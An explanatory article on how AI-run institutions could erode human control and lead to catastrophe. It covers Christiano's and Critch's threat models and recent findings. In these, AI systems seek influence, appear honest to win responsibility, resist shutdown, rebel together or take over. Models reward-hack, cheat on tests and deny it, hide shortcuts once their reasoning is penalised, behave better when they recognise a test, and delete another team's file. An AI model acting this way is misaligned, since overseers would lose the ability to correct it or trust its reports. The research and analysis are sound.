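# How losing control of AI-run institutions could lead to catastrophe

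## The claim and its first statements

Artificial intelligence (AI) does a growing share of the work and makes a growing share of the decisions in companies, markets and public offices. Since 2019, a number of researchers have argued that this could lead to a catastrophe for humanity. In their account, people gradually lose the ability to steer the institutions they depend on, and this loss either eventually becomes the catastrophe itself or helps to cause one. Other researchers also expect a catastrophe from AI, but they differ largely over its causes and think the prior state of human institutions would play little part.

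### An imaginary government

In an imaginary country, elections still take place and ministers still sign the orders, but AI systems do much of the work of government. One system decides who receives disability payments and health cover. Another scores bids for public contracts, and a third identifies people for the police to investigate. The people who used to do this work have retired, and the ministries have not replaced them. When a decision looks wrong, an official can read the system's explanation, but nobody in the office could work through the case by hand to test it. Changing supplier would take years, and payments would stop in the meantime.

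Each of these offices is an AI-mediated system, meaning an institution in which AI does much of the work or makes many of the decisions. The country's citizens have lost some of their societal control, which is people's collective ability to direct, correct or stop the institutions they depend on. A gradual decline in that ability is called erosion of control, whether or not anyone intends it. Nobody in the example intended it. Each ministry bought a system that was cheaper or quicker than its staff, and each purchase may have been sensible on its own.

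Such a decline could end in disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The people of the imaginary country are not yet disempowered, because voters could still elect a government willing to spend ten years and a great deal of money on training people to do the work again.

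An existential catastrophe is worse still. It means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A government that wrongly refuses people their benefits falls far short of this definition.

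Two more terms describe the AI systems themselves. A system has intent alignment if it is trying to do what the person or body it serves wants. Power-seeking means acting to gain resources or influence that the system was not meant to have, as the benefits system would if it gave itself access to police files in order to prevent its own replacement. The imaginary country has no need of either fault to get into trouble. Every system in it could be doing what its ministry asked, and the citizens would still find it hard to change course. (Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more widely, for how far an economy or a state, as well as an AI system, satisfies what people want.)

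### Nominal authority and effective control

Ministers in the imaginary country still have nominal authority, the right to give orders, but their effective control has weakened, meaning that their orders do less to change what happens.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in announcing a government of this type. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, set a two-year target for moving half of government sectors and services to agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions without waiting for a person. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making", and adds that the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it. In November the cabinet approved a strategy that aims to cut the time for government operations by at least half, according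 to Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*. Officials say that people remain in charge. One of them, Huda Al Hashimi, describes the approach as "Human leads, AI enables" in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). People would then have nominal authority, but their effective control will depend on whether an official who doubts a result has the time, the knowledge and a working alternative, and a target that rewards speed leaves less time.

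The US state of Michigan owns Bridges, the computer system that decides who qualifies for food aid and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. The consulting firm Deloitte has run the system since 2006, under contracts worth roughly $768 million, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*. In 2010 the state's auditor found that officials had not made sure they could operate Bridges without Deloitte, which had not passed on the necessary knowledge. The state now says it can. In 2025 Michigan denied Medicaid to Marie Noon, who has a rare form of arthritis. Her lawyer believes the system failed to identify her as disabled and so applied the wrong income rule. Noon paid for her own medicines until January 2026, when the state reversed its decision after months of appeals. Deloitte said it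 had found no fault that routinely denied Medicaid to disabled people.

Other states have had to wait for changes they ordered to their Deloitte-run Medicaid systems. State agencies legally "direct their operation", as a Deloitte executive told reporters, but KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* reported in 2024 that contracts cap the hours of changes a state can request each year. Florida, which set aside 12,600 hours a year, asked for an estimate for rewording the notices that tell people their benefits will end. Deloitte estimated about 28,000 hours and later offered a narrower job at 12,000. Kentucky needed ten months and more than half a million dollars to deal with a problem that had contributed to one woman losing her cover. In Texas, staff were relying on 45 temporary workarounds in 2023, one nearly 14 years old.

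KFF Health News does not describe any of this software as AI. Officials can lose effective control through contracts, costs and missing staff long before AI can outthink them. For the same reason, if officials cannot correct an AI system, AI is not necessarily the cause. Societal control also extends beyond the agency that owns the software. Noon had a lawyer, and in Tennessee, which also uses a system that Deloitte built, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the state had broken the law.

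The closest example in procurement is Albania, whose government promoted a chatbot named Diella to cabinet minister in 2025. The prime minister has said it will eventually help evaluate tenders. Prosecutors have since accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). An IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, told the German broadcaster DW that there is no public evidence that Diella makes decisions autonomously.

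The American data company Palantir is developing tools that would let British police investigators use AI to analyse the contents of mobile phones (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK*). Police forces can still drop such suppliers, though. Five forces in the English East Midlands are ending their part in a Palantir pilot (Amin, 2026, *Revealed*), and North Rhine-Westphalia in Germany is replacing the company with a German supplier (Bech-Nielsen, 2026, *Tysk politi dropper kontroversiell Palantir- krigsprogramvare*). A committee of British MPs has rejected the idea that dependence on one supplier is inevitable, and has urged the government to use a 2027 break clause in the health service's Palantir contract (UK Parliament, 2026, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*). A break clause gives effective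 control only while another supplier can do the job, and the MPs think one can. None of these governments is in the position of the imaginary government.

### Four routes from erosion to catastrophe

Suppose that erosion goes much further, and in most of the world. There are four ways in which it might lead to existential catastrophe.

Permanent disempowerment may itself be the catastrophe. People might live comfortably on payments from the state while AI systems make nearly all economic and political decisions, with no way for people ever to change this, by voting or otherwise. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for the economic version, in which people stay wealthy but their share of influence shrinks. They consider it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. A reader who cares about comfort but very little about self-government could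 accept every step of the forecast without considering the result a catastrophe.

Institutions may stop supplying what people need to live, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid households for land and energy until food and heating become unaffordable, even as the economy grows fast. Loss of control alone would not cause absolute disempowerment, because an institution that nobody can steer might go on feeding people unless something pushes it away from their needs.

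A takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes, may be easier if people have already delegated power to them. An AI system that set out to control a country would not have to break into its police and payment networks if it already ran them. Unlike permanent disempowerment or unmet needs, a takeover requires AI systems that seek power.

Lastly, a society may lose the ability to recover from a shock. If a war destroyed the imaginary country's data centres, the country would have no clerks who could pay pensions from paper files and no detectives used to working without the software. Other countries could send help, so the result would count as existential only if the shock were nearly worldwide and the collapse permanent.

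### Common causes

Erosion and catastrophe might also occur together without either causing the other. Fast AI progress and competition between companies or states could erode institutions and, separately, lead someone to build a system that kills everyone.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out a threat model, a chain of causes leading to a specified harm, that does not include erosion. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level and is likely to pass quickly to superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. They argue that such a system would very likely pursue goals, very likely the wrong ones, and that building it would be lethally dangerous. If they are right, keeping skilled people in institutions would not protect us from it. But they also hold that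 a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the outcome. Such a response requires governments that can still stop an industry, so erosion could matter even in this model by removing that ability.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, links both the erosion of human control and sudden takeover to the reliability of AI. Current AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and Skorburg thinks this gap protects against sudden takeover for now. Most ways of closing the gap will involve rebuilding human work around AI, which Skorburg fears more than a rebellion. If that is correct, erosion and the risk of takeover may rise together as AI becomes more reliable, so a correlation between them would be little evidence that one causes the other.

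To separate the two readings, researchers would have to compare places that use equally capable AI under similar competition but differ in how much they can still do for themselves. If the more dependent places suffer worse failures or take longer to recover, erosion is causing some of the damage. If the difference disappears once researchers control for capability and competition, those common causes explain it. An experiment in which some agencies kept trained staff and a manual fallback, while others with the same AI did not, would provide better evidence. Case histories would also help, especially if they showed whether a harmful system used access people had already given it or had to break in. Nobody can observe a series of existential catastrophes, so all this evidence would come from smaller failures, and researchers would have to argue that it applies to existential ones.

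The comparison does not apply to the route on which permanent disempowerment is itself the catastrophe, because erosion is then the early part of the disaster rather than a separate cause. That route requires evidence about whether the process would run to the end and whether people could reverse it. For the other routes, if common causes fully explain the link between erosion and catastrophe, keeping clerks in the benefits office does little to prevent extinction, while slowing AI development might help a good deal.

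### Wiener on speed

The idea that people might keep the authority to correct a machine but lose the ability to do so is much older than present AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere with it and change its policy.

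In his reply, Wiener concedes that people can perhaps, in principle, come to understand every part of any machine they build. But understanding takes time, and the machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it did so. Criticism then comes too late, just as a driver may react to a wall only after hitting it. Wiener concluded that to prevent disasters, people's understanding of their machines has to develop in step with the machines' performance. He drew on modest evidence from programs for playing checkers (draughts), which could adjust their own strategy based on past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

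Wiener also explained why an off switch is not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. Similarly, people may have the power to stop a machine but not know that they should until it is too late. Wiener imagined the owner of a bottle factory who sets it to maximum productivity. The owner has nominal authority throughout, but he goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

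Speed alone does not put a machine beyond human control. Anti-lock brakes act faster than any driver, but nobody thinks drivers have lost control of them, because engineers can test them in advance and correct a bad design in the next model. Wiener feared action that was also irreversible, "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody could step in before it was complete. When people can undo the damage, late criticism still does some good. Wiener's argument concerns machines and their operators. He did not describe how a whole society might come to depend on machines, although he thought growing efficiency brought nearer the machine dominance that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had foreseen.

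Near the end, Wiener argued that difficulties arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. A single person who takes part in a slow process, such as a stretch of political history, can see only a small part of it. Wiener applied this to the progress of science, but it applies just as well to an erosion of control that takes forty years.

### Bostrom on slow loss

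Bostrom's 2002 paper includes gradual loss among the existential risks to humanity. It sorts these risks into four classes, based on whether humanity reaches a "posthuman" stage, meaning a civilisation of far more capable beings such as machine intelligences or minds copied onto computers. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but never reaches the posthuman stage. In a shriek, a posthuman world realises only a very narrow band of what would have been desirable, for instance under a badly programmed superintelligence or a lasting tyranny. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything that people value.

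The whimper that most concerned Bostrom results from competition. Machine intelligences can copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them could be very fast. Whatever is most productive in their world may have nothing to do with what people value, and may not even involve consciousness. Anyone who spends resources on play, art or other unproductive "hobbies" therefore falls behind.

How far the hobbyists fall behind depends on property rights. Suppose they start with the same wealth as a group that reinvests everything, and their wealth grows by 4 per cent a year while the other group's grows by 5 per cent. After a century the hobbyists are about fifty times richer, but their share of the total has dropped from a half to 28 per cent, and after five centuries it is below 1 per cent. Bostrom called this being outcompeted in the relative sense, and thought it might or might not be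 a "whimper", depending on how much potential was wasted. Without nearly perfect enforcement of property rights, the more efficient types could take what the hobbyists own, and the hobbyists would die out. Taxing the non-hobbyists would help only if every society did it, since one that refused would outgrow the rest. Bostrom inferred that the only escape might be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, which could be a democratic world government.

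Bostrom called this chain of reasoning a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof. It is a looser precedent for the later argument about AI and institutions than the word "whimper" suggests, because a whimper begins only after a posthuman civilisation exists. If present-day people permanently lost control of their governments, the result would fit better among the crunches, which include a static social order that permanently halts progress, or among the shrieks if AI systems or a few of their owners took over. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs and advised against letting crunches dominate anyone's thinking. The mechanism he described is closer to the later argument than the whimper category is. Competition penalises whoever spends resources on human purposes, the loss can be relative or absolute, and restraint by some parties fails if others refuse. Bostrom added that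 near-term choices might decide whether such a process starts, and that it could be difficult or impossible to halt once under way.

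## Poor measures and failures that spread (2019)

Bostrom placed his whimper in a posthuman future. In March 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in the companies, police forces and governments of the nearer future, in an essay called *What failure looks like*. He too wrote of a whimper and a bang, but he explained how the first could lead to the second. In the whimper, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure until people can no longer steer society. In the bang, AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating with people, and so many institutions fail at once that nobody can restore them.

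He assumed that nobody had solved intent alignment, and that businesses and states would use AI widely before anything went badly wrong. But in the comments below the essay, he said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If AI progress were much faster, he expected the same basic problems to arise inside a single AI laboratory, and the prior state of other institutions to matter much less.

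### Measures that stop tracking their goals

Trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the one that works. The same method cannot help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows which advice was good, so someone has to understand the question. *What failure looks like* lists other such pairs, including reported life satisfaction and a good life, wealth on paper and effective control over resources, and reported crime and actual crime. Institutions already tend to favour whatever they can measure. Christiano thought machine learning would make this worse, because it can search through far more strategies than any human staff could try.

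He covers policing in only a few lines, and invented numbers make the stages easier to follow. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. The mayor hires a company whose AI system assigns patrols and runs the reporting website, and pays the company according to how far reported burglaries fall. In the first year, better patrols cut burglaries to 900 and reports fall from 500 to 450, so the measure and the goal improve together. In the second year, the system tests thousands of small changes to the website. One version asks for more proof of ownership, so more victims give up halfway and only 40 per cent report. Burglaries go back up to 1,000, but reports fall to 400. The system keeps this version because it produces fewer reports, although nobody planned to suppress complaints.

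If a household survey reveals the gap, officials can restore the old form and add the survey results to the contract. Christiano expected repairs like this to work for a while. But the company is now paid for good survey answers as well as for a low number of reports, and the next successful change might be to send reassuring messages in the week before the survey. Officials can ban that too, as long as they can still follow what the system does.

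Eventually the city's arrangements become too complicated for anyone to work out by reasoning where the measure is going wrong, so officials use AI to design the audits. They cannot judge an audit by reading it either, so they choose between audit systems by trial and error, using another measure, such as how rarely anyone overturns an audit's findings. The original problem now applies to the audits too. By this time, many other automated systems in the city also do better when crime looks low, including those that run the mayor's campaign and sell property. A large reform would work against all of them, and they would resist it even without coordinating.

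But people still know when they have been burgled, and insurers still receive their claims. The city would lose control only if these other sources of information failed too. Christiano argues that the same pressure acts on all of them, and that there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and informed observers could reasonably argue that the purposes AI systems served were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. One commenter expected this part of the problem to be solved by default, because people could also use better AI to improve their own reasoning. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps people understand their institutions as quickly as it makes those institutions harder to understand.

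### Training that selects for influence

Christiano's "bang" requires systems that seek power, unlike those in the burglary example, and he argued that ordinary training could produce them. Training tries out a vast number of policies, which are ways of turning what a system observes into what it does, and refines those that score well. Suppose one policy aims at what the developers intended, while another aims to gain influence and understands its situation. The second will also score well, because developers give more work and access to systems that perform well, so the developers cannot tell the two apart by their scores.

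Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. They might be common, because influence helps with many goals, whereas the intended goal is one narrow target. But training changes a policy gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. This only partly reassured Christiano. If the system's understanding of the goal is still imperfect when it reaches that level, a slight increase in influence-seeking might improve its score as much as a slightly better understanding of the goal. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

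Influence-seeking would be hard to remove once established. If a ministry gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. *What failure looks like* uses the term "immune systems" for efforts to suppress influence-seeking, and these work only while the people or programs responsible understand more than the systems they are checking. People will have to automate the checks when AI systems become more sophisticated than humans, and whoever trains the checking systems will face the same selection problem.

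The argument shows that a good score is weak evidence of good aims, but not that training will produce influence-seeking policies. Developers also have evidence besides the score, including a model's written reasoning and its behaviour in tests.

### From dependence to collapse

At first, influence-seeking systems would gain influence by being useful. They would run profitable services and give sensible advice, so institutions would have good reason to give them more work. Occasionally one would fail badly. Christiano imagined an automated company that takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system that seizes resources and resists being shut down. People would deal with such cases, but if they dealt with every small failure early, they might never see one large enough to justify an expensive alternative. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers, Christiano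 (2023) added that developers who train systems not to repeat each failure they can correct may end up with systems that misbehave only when the failure is too big to correct.

Meanwhile, society grows more dependent on automated systems. The turning point in *What failure looks like* comes when society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Until then, people can shut down a system that misbehaves and carry on, so the system does better by cooperating. After that point, an influence-seeking system may expect to gain more from the disorder such a failure would cause than from keeping its current role.

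Christiano expected the catastrophe to come during a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because people would then be least able to recover and because the shock could itself start the failures. A few systems would go wrong when they met conditions unlike those in their training. Their failures would make conditions stranger for the other systems, causing more of them to go wrong, and frightened people would add failures of their own. While it lasted, the catastrophe could look much like an ordinary accident or war, but afterwards powerful influence-seeking systems would remain, and people probably could not get rid of them.

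Failures that share a cause can be far more dangerous than independent ones. Suppose a country relies on ten automated systems for power, payments, food distribution and so on, and can cope with anything except all ten failing on the same day. Each fails on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, and the average wait would be about twenty million times the age of the universe. Now suppose the systems also share a component with a fault that stops them all on 0.1 per cent of days. The probability rises to about 1 in 1,000, or roughly once every three years. Each system now fails on about 1.1 per cent of days, barely more than before, so an inspector who examined them one at a time would find little wrong. The country could substantially reduce the risk of joint failure only by removing the shared fault, because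 making each system twice as reliable on its own would barely change that risk.

The calculation covers failure but not recovery. If all ten systems come back the next morning, the disruption is severe but brief. Later models of resilience cover cases where the systems stay down.

Systems might also fail together because each chooses to. Christiano compared this with a revolt or a coup. Suppose any six of the ten systems could take control if they acted together. If one rebelled alone, people would shut it down with the help of the other nine, so each system cooperates as long as it expects the others to. If each expects at least five others to rebel, it does better by rebelling too. Both patterns are stable. A war that reduced the number needed from six to three would make a joint rebellion easier to reach, and a few systems behaving strangely might be enough to persuade the rest. When he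 gave the talk in February 2023, Christiano thought people would probably be all right even if every deep-learning system turned against them at once. He put the probability of the outcomes he was describing at tens of per cent and did not consider them very likely.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned this step in the comments on the 2019 essay. He expected the most influential systems to police one another, because they would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe. The world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, he argued, but that does not make such coups likely. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, replied that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords at around the same time without much coordination. Dai thought today's leaders hold back because they would gain nothing from a coup. Ngo thought coordination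 would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies but fairly easy for those about as powerful as countries. If so, the danger depends heavily on how much power people give each system. Later, more formal arguments about takeover also address this question.

### Ignored orders and military force

Christiano also described a bloodless version. As armies, police forces and civil services become more automated, leaders depend on more and more machinery to command them. Eventually military leaders issue an order that has no effect. They respond forcefully, but the response depends on the same machinery and also fails. Like the ministers in the imaginary country, they have nominal authority but little effective control, though here the systems beneath them have aims of their own.

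Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, objected that this telling hides the role of military force. By that stage, he argued, any army worth having would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with people would have force that even a united humanity could not overcome. He pointed to an article in the American outlet Vox, whose writer had read the essay as a story about human irrelevance and social breakdown, without robot armies. Christiano accepted that he had miscommunicated the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He still defended the ignored order as accurate, arguing that AI systems would have easier ways to take control than winning a clean war, so people would probably lose control before a robot army could defeat a united humanity.

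He had deliberately left armies out of the whimper scenario. People can easily check whether robots are killing anyone, so he thought developers could probably prevent the killing, at least for a time, even while AI systems pursued badly chosen goals in ways nobody could understand.

Shulman also doubted that the whimper could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose almost everything else. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow shortly, perhaps within about a year, and that his essay was misleading on this point. He had focused on the earlier period because it was people's last chance to change the outcome. On this view the whimper leaves little time to act, and a government that needs ten years to train replacement staff,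 as the imaginary one did, would be too slow.

### Gaming in AI training

AI developers regularly see a small version of the burglary problem, which they call reward hacking: a model raises its score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. One way to catch it is to read the reasoning that current models write before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

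Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that the 61 per cent fall was in how often words related to hacking appeared. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26 per cent more common. A developer who only counted the words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half while it was growing. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

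This closely matches the stage at which an attempt to fix the measure damages it. But the run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Google could also discover the problem by comparing the reasoning with the solutions, much as the city compared reports with a survey. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Christiano's argument depends on a later stage, in which nobody has a second measure to compare with the first.

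Gaming is widespread, but its frequency varies greatly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the safety company Gray Swan runs AI agents through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In one, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Astra's low rate is evidence against the idea that gaming must increase as models improve.

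A low score can also mean that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), a researcher writing as peralice took a task on which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, compared with a fall from 57 to 53 per cent for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and peralice considers it very tentative. Still, it shows how tests could come to favour systems that seem honest. Christiano had the same worry about promoting systems that seem straightforward.

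There is less evidence that training selects for influence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) makes the related argument that attending to whatever the grader wants reliably earns a high score under almost any scoring rule. It cites earlier work in which OpenAI's o3 model increasingly reasoned about its grader during a training run without safety training. But a system that wants a high score does not necessarily want power. Christiano linked the two by arguing that the surest way to keep a high score might be to take control of whatever records it. He thought training on detected cheating could teach a model either to stop cheating or to make sure nobody could mark it down, and he did not know which was more likely.

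Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to game coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotage. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an attempt by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute to reproduce this with openly available models. The models consistently learned to game the tasks, but the wider misbehaviour appeared in only some models and runs. Learning to game a measure therefore does not reliably produce the kind of system that Christiano's bang requires.

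### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, automated trading systems helped cause a sudden fall in US share prices that became known as the Flash Crash. The main indices, already down more than 4 per cent from the previous day, dropped a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

In a joint report that September, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced much of the fall to an investment firm that was selling 75,000 futures contracts (agreements tied here to the future level of a share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The firm's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were rapidly passing the same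 contracts back and forth. This raised the volume and made it a poor measure of demand, so the program sold faster even though few buyers who would keep the contracts remained. As prices fell, many firms' automated systems paused, and buyers for individual shares disappeared too.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in other securities, which had gone through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below what those securities had been worth shortly before.

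The regulators took almost five months to explain a fall that lasted minutes. Wiener had worried about this gap between machine speed and human understanding. The crash did limited damage because the exchange had installed the brake in advance and could undo the worst trades. In Christiano's cascade, as in the crash, one system's behaviour creates the abnormal conditions that disrupt the next. The crash isn't evidence that systems might rebel together, since these programs followed fairly simple rules and none of them sought influence. It is also a poor guide to how well society could recover from failures outside finance, because a hospital's day without electricity can't be undone the way a trade can.

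### Shared errors among AI models

The ten systems in the calculation would be especially vulnerable if they all ran on the same AI model, or on models with the same weaknesses. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten AI agents based on one model in a simulated forecasting market with 50 questions. The errors of agents that shared a model had an average correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A group of N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to roughly N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, which for ten agents is 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

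Buying from different companies does not entirely solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, and the largest and most accurate models made the most similar errors, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. This matters for Christiano's immune systems, because an AI checker may miss the same faults as the AI it checks.

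*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures are weaker evidence of shared flaws than they appear, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data.

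Differences in question difficulty can create a similar impression. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of excess agreement depends on how researchers expect independent models to behave and on which models and questions they include. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always answer correctly, and each model independently gets 60 per cent of the hard half right, the figure rises to 76 per cent. Human experts also tend to fail on hard questions, so to show that AI makes institutions more fragile, researchers would have to compare its shared errors with those of the people it replaces.

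Economists and computer scientists who study "algorithmic monoculture" often start from a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises. A shared scoring rule may leave society worse off than a mixture of less accurate, independent judgements, even if it looks like the best choice to each decision-maker. If every employer screens applicants with the same rule, someone it wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply.

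That falls short of all ten of a country's essential systems failing on the same day. In the studies of shared errors, every model answers the same questions, whereas a power network and a benefits office do different work, and a bad forecast in one would not necessarily stop the other. They could still fail together if they relied on the same supplier, data centre or software component. Records of outages would be better evidence of that risk than AI models' benchmark scores.

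## Competition that removes people from production (2021–2023)

In the threat models that followed Christiano's, companies automate because their rivals do, until the economy can run without people and stops serving them. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power, and no single system, company or person is to blame for it.

### Companies that trade with one another

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers support their families, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that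 carry raw materials between other automated companies. The company is still growing, but it no longer makes anything for people. Alexander called an economy of such companies an "ascended economy".

He did not expect it to happen, partly because he thought superintelligence would arrive before anyone could build an economy around it. He could imagine a steel company and a maker of mining robots that sold only to each other and expanded forever. But companies start by selling to people, or to other companies that do, and every chain of investment ends with human shareholders, so a closed loop would form only by accident. This might happen through gradual drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from its human customers, and each layer departs slightly from what its own customers want, the mine may end up doing something that no person asked for.

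### The production web

In March 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how competition might remove people from production without an accident. In the main story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, automated companies come to trade mostly with one another because they negotiate faster than companies that have to wait for people.

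The story begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. The managers soon find that it can direct their staff without their involvement. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

The most automated companies then begin to deal with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can supply everything they need, and Critch calls this group a production web. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages, and everyone else gets plenty of cheap goods.

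Regulators cannot keep up. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Lawyers cannot easily show that the companies are doing harm, because the test in competition law is consumer welfare, and consumers are better off. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the businesses are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

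By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the production web for their basic needs, and its facilities are too well defended for anyone to shut down. The companies no longer need people's goodwill, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, none of which machines need, and humanity dies out. On this route to catastrophe, people's needs go unmet while the economy booms by every usual measure.

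Most of these steps exaggerate something familiar, such as a supplier that customers cannot leave or a regulator short of information. The exception is the last step, in which companies that began by serving customers and shareholders let both die. Critch does not explain in the story why they would. He says only that the companies' aims amount loosely to "maximizing production" and are really opaque settings left over from the early days of the management software.

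### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls what drives the story a robust agent-agnostic process, his general term for a process among many agents that tends to play out the same way whichever of them carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take turns leading. Anyone who wanted to keep one walker out of the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's plan.

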